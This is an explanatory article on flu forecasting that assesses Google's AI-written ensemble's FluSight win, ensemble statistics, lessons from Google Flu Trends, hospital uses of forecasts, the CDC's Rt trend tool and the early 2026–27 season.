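Google led in its first season, an exception to the link with experience, but its team was not entirely new to flu forecasting. *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented UMass-flusion, the model that won in 2023–24, and one of the paper's four authors, Nicholas Reich, later helped to lead Google's forecasting work. UMass-flusion was also new to the rankings when it won, but it came from a university whose earlier model had finished fourth and sixth.

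ERA can also draw on the experience of teams outside Google's project, as it did when it rebuilt their COVID-19 models from short public descriptions. Google's result therefore suggests that a new entrant can acquire in one season much of what other teams learned over several, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was unnecessary.

The other two patterns still hold. Google's entry is an ensemble, and the CDC's ensemble again finished near the top. One win for AI-written programs also doesn't show that they are a consistently better type of model, since statistical and mechanistic models have each won a season.

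### Thousands of forecasts, few independent tests

A complete set of state forecasts for 2025–26, including Washington DC, contains 5,508 forecasts (51 places × 27 rounds × 4 weeks per round). Most weeks were the target of four successive rounds, so these forecasts cover only 1,530 outcomes (51 places × 30 weeks). A team that expected flu to peak later than it did would usually be wrong about the same week several times, so the ranking is less secure than one based on 5,508 separate outcomes.

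The 1,530 outcomes aren't independent either. If flu rises faster than expected in both Ohio and Indiana, a model that is good at forecasting fast rises gains on its rivals twice, but the second gain adds little new evidence. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent tests:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of places and r is the average correlation between places in one model's lead over another. If r is 0.3, the 51 places count as 51 ÷ 16, or about three independent tests. If r is 0.1, they count as between eight and nine. Adding more places would hardly increase these numbers, because the equivalent number of independent tests can never exceed 1/r.

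Successive weeks overlap in a similar way. If the correlation between one round's lead and the next round's is 0.5, and it halves with each further week, the 27 rounds count as about nine independent ones. If the four horizons in each round also rise and fall together, the season amounts to about 29 independent tests (3.2 × 9).

Such a small number matters when two models have similar scores. Suppose model A averages a WIS of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale and model B averages 0.26. Suppose also that the difference between their scores on individual forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.10 divided by the square root of the number of independent tests.

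| Independent tests | Standard error | A's lead of 0.01, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5,508 | 0.0013 | 7.4 |
| 29 | 0.019 | 0.5 |

Luck could easily produce A's lead in 29 independent tests, but almost never in 5,508. With 29 tests, the lead would have to be nearly 0.04 to be convincing.

The correlations in this example are invented, but researchers could estimate the real uncertainty from the hub's public files. For example, they could build thousands of artificial seasons by drawing whole blocks of weeks at random from the real one, keeping all the states together, and recalculate the ranking for each. If Google came first in 95% of these seasons, its lead would look solid. If it came first in 40% and a rival in 35%, the two would be nearly tied. This method uses data from only one winter, so it can't show how the models would perform in a very different one.

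Some past rankings contained near-ties. In 2022–23, the second, third and fourth models on the logarithmic scale all had a relative WIS of 0.70 to two decimal places. The winner, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, was somewhat ahead at 0.66. CMU-TimeSeries ranked fourth on that scale but second when Mathis and colleagues scored admissions rather than their logarithms.

It is easier to show that a model beats a naive forecast than that it beats another good model, because two good models differ from each other much less than either differs from the naive forecast. Schienle reports that in the German hub, most differences between the models and a baseline that repeats the latest value were statistically significant once the analysis included separate age groups. This is evidence that the models have skill.

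The season also had few separate epidemics, mainly the influenza A wave of December and the influenza B wave of March. In mid-February the CDC reported that A was falling and B rising in most of the country, but trends varied by region, which provides some extra tests of the models. Still, a model whose assumptions happened to suit the H3N2 wave would have forecast better in nearly every state at once, and it might have no such advantage in a winter dominated by another strain.

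### Google's COVID-19 and RSV forecasts

Google's live forecasts for the other two viruses add evidence because they test the same method on different epidemics. In May, Dorfman and Brenner ranked Google first for all three viruses by season-averaged WIS relative to the CDC's ensemble for each. They showed the scores in a bar chart but didn't state the margins. The phrase "matched or outperformed" in the abstract by Martinson and colleagues allows for some ties with those ensembles.

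Bracher and Funk also write that Google's system topped the leaderboard for all three diseases. They are independent of Google and had just criticised its earlier study, so their acceptance of the live test lends the result some support. But they cite Martinson and colleagues for the result, so their statement isn't a second calculation of the scores.

The COVID-19 field was smaller than the flu field. Delphi's list for the year to February 2026 contains 20 COVID-19 models, while teams submitted 53 flu models to FluSight in 2025–26. Two of the 20 are the hub's own baseline and ensemble, and five come from the CDC's forecasting centre. With fewer rivals, any one model has a better chance of coming first by luck. A clear lead over the COVID-19 ensemble would still be impressive, because that ensemble has been hard to beat. No live model beat it in Delphi's 2024–25 scoring, whereas at least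 one flu model has beaten the FluSight ensemble in every season in the table above.

The RSV comparison is probably the weakest of the three. The CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) warns that individual models can outperform an ensemble, especially one that combines only a few models, and the agency will display an ensemble of just two. Beating a small ensemble is weaker evidence of skill than beating one with several dozen members. Google's RSV result is more interesting as a test of whether the system can produce a useful model with little past data.

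Three first places are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose Google's method is either clearly the best, and would win 60% of such contests, or one of six equally good methods, and would win one in six. A single first place is 3.6 times as likely if the method is clearly the best. Three independent first places would be 3.6³, or about 47, times as likely. If the same lucky circumstance produced all three, they would be no stronger evidence than one.

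Google's results on the three diseases are partly independent evidence. The viruses and their waves differ, so luck with the shape of the H3N2 wave wouldn't explain a win on RSV. But the same hospitals reported all three diseases through the same system, with the same disruptions at Thanksgiving and Christmas, so an approach that suited that winter's reporting could have helped Google on all three. Results from a second winter would therefore add more evidence than results on a fourth disease from the same winter.

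The three results are also stronger evidence for the method than for the flu model. Google_SAI-FluEns forecasts only flu, and the COVID-19 entry is a separate ensemble. If all three did well, the most likely common cause is the way Google's team and ERA produce and combine models.

### Did AI beat people, or did an ensemble beat single models?

The ranking compares an ensemble of AI-written programs with a mix of other entries. Google's lead could come from better individual programs, from combining them, or from tuning them closely to the score, and a first place doesn't show which of these explains it.

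Combining models is not enough to win. In 2021–22, the ensembles that teams submitted had relative WIS values from 0.85 (fourth overall) to 1.81 (second from last). It isn't necessary either, because Mathis and colleagues classify that season's winner as a statistical model and the next season's as a mechanistic one, and label neither an ensemble. Google also faced other ensembles in 2025–26. The CDC's list of contributors for 11 February includes one from Columbia University and two from Georgia Tech.

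Google's internal ensemble had advantages over the CDC's that have little to do with AI. The CDC gives every eligible entry the same weight. In 2021–22, only five of the 21 models from outside teams beat the baseline, and the ensemble still came second. In 2023–24, nine contributed models did worse than the baseline. The CDC accepts these weak models partly because it cannot know before the season which ones will fail. A single team can test all its candidates on the same past data, drop the poor ones and look for models that complement each other.

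| | Google_SAI-FluEns | FluSight ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Programs written by ERA | Entries from many teams, including Google |
| Control over members | One team can choose and revise them | Each outside team controls its own |
| Purpose | Google's entry in the contest | The CDC's public forecast |

The CDC's ensemble also doesn't represent human modellers at their best, since it takes the middle of all the submitted forecasts, and six entries beat it. The best human-built model is a higher standard, and Google's model beat that too by coming first.

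A fairer test of AI against people would first compare ERA's individual programs with single models written by human teams. It would then compare an ensemble of ERA's programs with an equally large ensemble of human-written models, chosen with the same data and the same care. If ERA won both comparisons, its programs would be better individually. If it won only the second, its advantage would come from producing a useful variety of programs.

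Google's other flu entry, Google_SAI-FluBoostQR, seems from its name to be a single model based on boosted quantile regression, a machine learning method that estimates each quantile directly. If so, the difference in accuracy between Google's two entries would give a rough idea of how much the ensemble added.

### Why independent errors matter

Whoever writes the models, an ensemble improves on its members mainly when their errors differ. For N unbiased models of equal accuracy, with an average correlation r between their errors, the typical error of their average is:

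ensemble error ÷ error of one model = √(1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r)

The first term shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the second approaches r, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share. The table gives the ratio for a small and a large ensemble.

| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 28 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

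Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces the error more than averaging 28 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. A small internal ensemble can therefore beat a large public one if its members differ enough, even when they are individually no better. The CDC uses a median rather than an average, so the formula applies only approximately, but a median can't cancel a shared error either.

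Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, argue that epidemic models are too alike. They compared the models' errors in forecasting weekly COVID-19 cases from July 2020 to December 2022 and found an average correlation of about 0.60 between models. When they sorted the models into four groups, the average within a group was 0.91, so the dozens of models were in effect a few families, built with similar methods from similar data.

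Dudley and Eisenberg's main example is the CDC's ensemble for COVID-19 deaths between April 2020 and November 2021. It combined 28 models and had an average error of 0.66 relative to the baseline, against 0.67 for the best single model. They consider this a small improvement for so many models. They overestimate what independent models could have achieved, because they divide the error by the number of models instead of by the square root of that number. Their general argument is still right, as the formula above confirms.

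Comparing an ensemble with the best model is also a hard test, since nobody knows which model is best until afterwards. The median contributor in that period had an error of 0.87. A health department choosing one model in advance could easily have picked one with a similar error, so the ensemble's 0.66 was a large practical gain. An ensemble is useful in FluSight for the same reason, since the winners there change.

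### If many teams used similar AI

Google's success may lead other teams to use ERA or similar tools. The individual forecasts could improve while the CDC's ensemble improved very little, because the models' errors could become more alike. Suppose AI tools cut every model's error by 20% but raised the correlation between errors from 0.6 to 0.9. With 28 models, the ensemble's error would go from 0.78 to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 times the original error of a single model, a drop of about 3%.

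A median also offers less protection when several entries fail together. If nine models forecast 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 admissions, the median is 100. If the team at 105 switches to a faulty program that forecasts 130, the median stays at 100. But if the teams at 85, 95, 105 and 115 all switch to programs with the same fault and forecast 130, the median rises to 120. The CDC would also have trouble noticing the problem, because close agreement between four teams is normally reassuring.

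Some evidence suggests that AI-written programs resemble one another. Aygün and colleagues report that in one test, solutions generated by ERA's tree search had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.85, where 1 is the closest possible match. They also found that separate searches on very different forecasting datasets often settled on gradient boosting. Neither finding shows whether the programs make the same errors, because similar programs can fail in different weeks and even dissimilar ones can make the same mistake if they rely on the same incomplete data.

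General-purpose forecasting models could have the same effect. *Chronos-2* (2026) describes one such model, which its developers tested against RespiCast, the European forecasting hub for respiratory diseases. Without task-specific training, the model beat the hub's ensemble at longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infections. Live results would be more convincing, because comparisons with archived forecasts can suffer from the same data revisions that undermined Google's COVID-19 study. The developers recommend adding the model to existing ensembles, particularly where specialist teams are scarce. One copy would add a different approach, but if twenty teams submitted lightly adjusted versions, the hub would mostly be counting nearly the same forecast twenty times.

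AI could equally make ensembles more diverse. Writing an unusual model by hand takes a lot of work, and a team gets little credit if the model finishes 15th. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest that hubs publish how much each model improves the ensemble, alongside the model's own accuracy, and that modellers train their models to avoid errors the ensemble already makes. ERA can work with any score a computer can calculate, including how much a program improves the ensemble's forecasts for past weeks. A search using that score could keep a program that ranks badly on its own but does well when most others fail. The FluSight ranking rewards each model's own accuracy, so it gives teams no direct reason to run such a search.

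### Google Flu Trends

Google has appeared to succeed at flu prediction before. Google Flu Trends, which ran publicly from November 2008 to August 2015, used web searches to estimate the current share of doctor's visits due to flu-like illness. Official figures took one to two weeks to appear, while search data were available within about a day. Google's researchers tested 50 million common search terms against past CDC data and built the original model from 45 of them. On data they had held back for testing, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

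Within months of its launch, the model greatly underestimated the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which began in spring, outside the usual season. Google revised it, but in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates rose to about twice the CDC's figures. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) showed that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from two-week-old CDC data would have been more accurate.

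Several weaknesses probably contributed. With 50 million candidates, some search terms will match past flu seasons by chance or because they are popular in winter. People's searches also change for reasons other than illness, such as alarming news coverage or changes to Google's search suggestions. Flu Trends was not regularly corrected against the latest official counts, so its errors could persist for months.

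ERA has a weakness similar to the first, because it also tries many candidates and keeps those that fit past data best. The second should be less serious. FluSight gives every team the newest hospital counts each Wednesday, and ERA's COVID-19 programs forecast from official admissions rather than from searches. A program that starts from last week's count can still miss a change in direction, but it is unlikely to forecast twice the true level for a whole winter. Google's forecasts are also now public before the outcome is known, alongside dozens of competing ones, so outsiders could spot a decline in accuracy within a few weeks.

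## What can health services do with better flu forecasts?

The best-documented use of FluSight is in public messages. In its weekly flu report of 30 November 2026, the CDC predicted 10,900 to 41,400 hospital admissions in the week ending 12 December, and said flu would account for 2% to 9.2% of emergency department visits. The same report urged people to get vaccinated and to start antiviral drugs early if they fall ill. A forecast like this supports the message that flu is probably increasing. But the top of the admissions range is almost four times the bottom, so the forecast gives a hospital little idea of how many nurses to schedule.

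California's health department has a dashboard that displays results from university modelling teams, according to *CalCAT* (2026), an account from the national council of state epidemiologists (CSTE). The department also built its own modelling group, which submits forecasts to FluSight.

For planning further ahead, health services had the CDC's August 2025 outlook. The combined peak of flu, COVID-19 and RSV hospitalizations was 15% lower than the previous season's, within the CDC's 20% margin. But the COVID-19 peak fell by half, while the CDC had expected it to be similar or higher. The outlook was therefore useful for planning total beds, but a hospital that relied on it to stock COVID-19 drugs would have bought too many.

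### Hoped-for uses

Forecasters hope for much more. Yarbrough (2026), in *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC*, describes one of six new flu modelling centres that the CDC is funding. Yarbrough says that with good warning, hospitals could bring in extra staff, and health services could change the timing and supply of vaccines, antivirals and home tests, but gives no example of a hospital that acted on a forecast. Hospitals do want better forecasts. Douglas Sawyer of MaineHealth, Maine's biggest hospital system, recalls in Gavi's *The Elusive Goal of Nationwide Disease Prediction* that at the height of the pandemic "we were not good at forecasting the demand".

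Some of these decisions need more notice than FluSight gives. A flu vaccine takes about two weeks to work, and the CDC's public forecast of 11 November extended only to 28 November, so someone vaccinated on 11 November would have been protected for only the last few days it covered. Forecasts a few weeks ahead are better suited to staffing and to stocking pharmacies with antivirals.

A forecast can be accurate without benefiting patients. To measure the benefit, researchers could give detailed forecasts to some hospitals but not others, then compare cancelled operations, overtime and waiting times. Scores like the WIS cannot replace such a trial, partly because people may respond to a forecast in ways that make it less accurate. If a forecast of 1,000 admissions prompts precautions that reduce the number to 800, the forecast gets a worse score even though it helped prevent 200 admissions.

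### When a better forecast changes a decision

Suppose a hospital can take 120 flu patients a week. Staffing an extra ward for a week costs $60,000, while running out of room costs $300,000 in cancelled operations and emergency staff. Opening the ward is worthwhile if:

chance of more than 120 patients × $300,000 > $60,000

The hospital should therefore open the ward when the chance is above 20%, which means whenever the forecast's 0.8 quantile is above 120.

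The table compares an old and a new forecasting model over five invented weeks. Each forecast gives the 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 quantiles, and the WIS uses only these three. To keep the example simple, the extra ward is always big enough, and any shortage costs the same.

| Week | Old forecast | New forecast | Admitted | WIS, old and new | Ward opened | Effect of the new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
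| Quiet | 45, 60, 75 | 44, 50, 56 | 50 | 7.3, 1.6 | With neither | None |
| Busy | 70, 100, 130 | 88, 100, 112 | 102 | 8.7, 3.9 | With the old only | Saves $60,000 |
| Fast rise | 70, 90, 110 | 90, 115, 140 | 135 | 37.0, 13.3 | With the new only | Saves $240,000 |
| Peak | 150, 200, 250 | 155, 170, 185 | 165 | 25.0, 5.7 | With both | None |
| Just over the limit | 70, 105, 140 | 100, 108, 116 | 122 | 15.0, 10.8 | With the old only | Costs $240,000 |

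The new model has a better WIS every week, but using it changes the hospital's decision in only three weeks. In the peak week, its WIS is 19 points better, but this saves the hospital nothing because both forecasts are far above 120. In the busy week, a 5-point improvement saves $60,000.

In the last week, the hospital does worse with the new model, even though its forecast is better. The model puts the chance of more than 120 patients just under 20%, so the hospital keeps the ward closed and ends up two beds short. This may be bad luck, since an event with that chance should happen almost one time in five. Over the five weeks, the new model reduces the average WIS by 62% but the hospital's costs by only 12.5%, from $480,000 to $420,000.

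A hospital with different costs would need a different quantile. If a shortage cost $1.2 million, the threshold would be 5% and the hospital would use the 0.95 quantile. The WIS combines all 23 quantiles, so the model with the best WIS may not be the best for a particular hospital.

The threshold also works only if the forecast probabilities are reliable in the weeks when the decision is close. Those are often weeks of rapid change, like the ones in December and January when the FluSight ensemble's national forecasts failed. *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs* (Makkuni and Joshi, 2026) therefore argues for also checking whether a model's forecasts are consistently too high or too low and whether they lag behind events. For example, a forecast that repeats last week's number can score well but never predict a rise.

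### From a state to a single hospital

Flu trends can differ greatly within one state. *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks* (Halliburton, 2026) reports that in October 2026, the CDC put the probability that flu was growing in Missouri at over 99%. For a group of counties in the middle of the state, the probability was only 58%, which the CDC classes as "not changing". A hospital there that relied on the state's trend could have opened a ward too early.

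Even a perfect state forecast leaves a single hospital with a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a state will have exactly 1,000 admissions in a week, and one hospital normally treats 2% of them. The hospital should expect 20 patients, but chance alone would produce anything from 12 to 29 in about 95% of such weeks. If the hospital's share can also vary between 1.5% and 3%, the expected number ranges from 15 to 30.

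FluSight also forecasts admissions, whereas a ward manager needs to know how many beds will be full:

occupied beds ≈ admissions per day × average stay in days

With ten admissions a day, a hospital needs about 40 beds if patients stay four days and 60 if they stay six. The average stay depends on who is ill, so a wave among older people could fill more beds than a wave of the same size among young adults.

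Makkuni and Joshi point out that places with limited capacity, particularly those serving rural or vulnerable populations, are especially sensitive to errors in local forecasts. If ten more patients arrive than expected, a rural hospital may have to send them to another town, while a large one can move them between wards.

### Smaller areas, other countries and new diseases

AI-written models could help most in places that can't afford a forecasting team. According to Makkuni and Joshi, many existing methods take more manual work to prepare and maintain than health departments can manage. ERA can do much of the programming in hours. But few local health departments have the regular counts, fixed forecasting task and agreed scoring method that FluSight provides.

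Patchy data is the main obstacle to forecasting for smaller areas. Makkuni and Joshi forecast COVID-19 hospitalizations one week ahead in 60 of Pennsylvania's 67 counties, leaving out seven with missing or irregular reports. Where a county had no figures for an indicator such as symptom searches, they used the state's, which removes the local detail that a county model is meant to capture. When they asked an LLM for forecasts directly, it did not consistently beat simple statistical methods. Using the LLM to predict indicators for a conventional model worked better, but still did not beat simpler methods everywhere. ERA doesn't use an LLM in either of these ways, so these results don't show how well ERA would forecast for a county. It would need several seasons of local admissions data, preferably with the counts as first published, and a way to use data from neighbouring areas when local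 numbers are small.

To make similar forecasts, another country would need a regular flu count with a stable definition and a record of how many hospitals report. Germany's forecasting hub already has suitable data, so a team could run a new ERA search there fairly easily. Reusing the American programs would be riskier, because a program fitted to a winter peak around the new year would be wrong in Australia, where winter comes in the middle of the year, and in tropical countries, where seasons are less regular. Where hospitals rarely test for flu, cheaper programming won't help much until someone pays for the tests.

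A new disease is the hardest to forecast because at first ERA has no past outcomes to score programs on. Google's live RSV forecasts suggest that its system can work with a short record, but RSV is a familiar virus that returns every winter. For an unknown virus, a team could score programs on the early weeks of earlier epidemics, such as the 2009 flu pandemic and COVID-19. It would also need, for the new virus, the first hospital counts and estimates of how quickly it spreads and how often it causes severe illness. With so few past pandemics to learn from, a search could easily find programs that fit those pandemics but forecast the next one poorly.

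Early in a pandemic, comparing possible responses may be more useful than making a single forecast. The new Texas centre plans to simulate different flu pandemics and test strategies against them. Lauren Ancel Meyers, who leads it, told Yarbrough that models can help plan how to use existing antivirals in the months before a vaccine is ready.

### The CDC's October 2026 forecasting tool

In early October 2026, the CDC launched a website that it said could identify peaks of flu, COVID-19 and RSV two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches in states, and up to a week and a half earlier in communities (WSB-TV, *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever*, 2026). This does not mean that the site predicts a peak three weeks before it happens.

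CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* shows whether infections are probably rising or falling by estimating Rt, the average number of people each infected person infects. Infections grow when Rt is above 1 and decline when it is below 1. The CDC labels an area "growing" if the probability that Rt is above 1 exceeds 90%, and "declining" if that probability is under 10%, with three categories in between. The CDC warns that these trends give only the direction, so hospitals can still be full while infections are falling.

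The CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics built the model with two other parts of the agency. CDC's *Behind the Model* explains how it works:

1. The model takes daily emergency department visits for each disease and adjusts them for late reports, the day of the week and changes in total visits.
2. It projects the visits two weeks ahead, assuming that they follow a smooth curve.
3. It shifts the curve back in time to estimate infections, because people reach an emergency department some days after infection. For flu, the average delays the CDC gives add up to about five days.
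4. It calculates Rt by comparing new infections with the earlier infections that caused them.

People with flu infect others about 3.5 days after catching it, on average. If infections grow by 5% a day, Rt is roughly 1.05 to the power of 3.5, or 1.19.

Emergency department visits mostly come several days after infection, so the estimate of today's Rt depends partly on projected visits. Using projections lets the tool give an early signal but makes that signal less certain. The smooth curve keeps small fluctuations from changing the estimate much, though it may delay recognition of a sudden turn.

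A tool could plausibly identify a peak in flu infections about two weeks sooner than hospital admissions counts do. If infections peak on a Monday, emergency visits and admissions peak around that Saturday. The next week's lower admissions count comes out on the Wednesday 16 days after infections peaked. A tool that identified the peak immediately would save all 16 days, but in practice confirming it takes some time.

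The published evidence does not directly test the CDC's figure. The agency reports that the new model matched or beat its older one at predicting one week ahead in the 2024–25 season, but that does not measure how well it finds peaks. CDC's *Partnership Spotlight* describes a study with New Mexico's health department in which Rt estimates gave early warning of rising COVID-19 in May 2024 and helped distinguish a real decline from late reporting in September. That study used the older model, did not cover flu, and tested the warnings but not whether they led to better decisions.

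A separate state-level warning system for flu-like illness, flu and RSV offers some indirect support. *A prospective real time early warning system to anticipate onsets and peaks* reports that the system detected 97% of peaks in real time in 2024–25, on average two weeks ahead. More than 82% of its warnings were correct, so up to about one in six was a false alarm. A hospital that opened a ward after every warning would sometimes open one unnecessarily.

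As the CDC describes it, its tool does not use Google's flu model. The two could still be useful together, since a FluSight model forecasts the number of admissions in a state and the CDC tool shows whether infections are rising or falling in a group of counties. These local trends aren't available everywhere, because some jurisdictions don't share data at that level and the CDC gives no estimate where there were no visits for the disease on more than 20% of days in the past eight weeks.

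### The 2026–27 season so far

The current season started unusually early. ABC News' *Flu hospitalization rate at highest level for this time of year* (2026) reported that flu indicators had been rising since late August and early September. By late October, the hospitalization rate was the highest for the time of year since the 2009–10 pandemic season. Rivers (2026) reported in *Outbreak Outlook* that flu accounted for 2.2% of emergency department visits in mid-November, compared with 0.4% a year earlier.

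An early flu season is not necessarily a severe one. By 4 December, the CDC estimated at least 6.4 million illnesses, 85,000 hospitalizations and 4,800 deaths, according to ABC News' *Flu is surging across the US, fueled by shopping and holiday gatherings* (2026). Thirty states had high or very high levels of flu-like illness, almost double the number a week earlier, but the agency still rated the season's severity as low.

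The main flu virus has also changed from H3N2 to H1N1, which made up 98.8% of the influenza A samples that public health laboratories subtyped in the week ending 21 November. This season's scores will show whether last winter's leading models can forecast a different strain equally well.

The FluSight ensemble's early forecasts have been reasonable but imprecise. On 11 November, the CDC forecast 8,300 to 34,400 admissions for the week ending 28 November. The reported number was 17,955, according to Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a site that republishes CDC data. That is well inside the range, but the range was so wide that the number was likely to fall within it. Incomplete reporting may also be a bigger problem than last winter. In the 11 November round, 30 states had complete data from fewer than 80% of their hospitals, compared with 26 in the 11 February round.

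Google is not on the list of contributors to the 11 November ensemble, which combined 46 forecasts from 36 groups. The list covers only that week's eligible forecasts, so Google may have joined later or submitted a forecast that the CDC left out. Three earlier winners returned: CMU-TimeSeries, UMass-flusion and PSI-PROF.

It is too early for a meaningful ranking. If the CDC has kept last season's four forecast horizons, it can't fully score even the 11 November round until it publishes admissions for the week ending 5 December.
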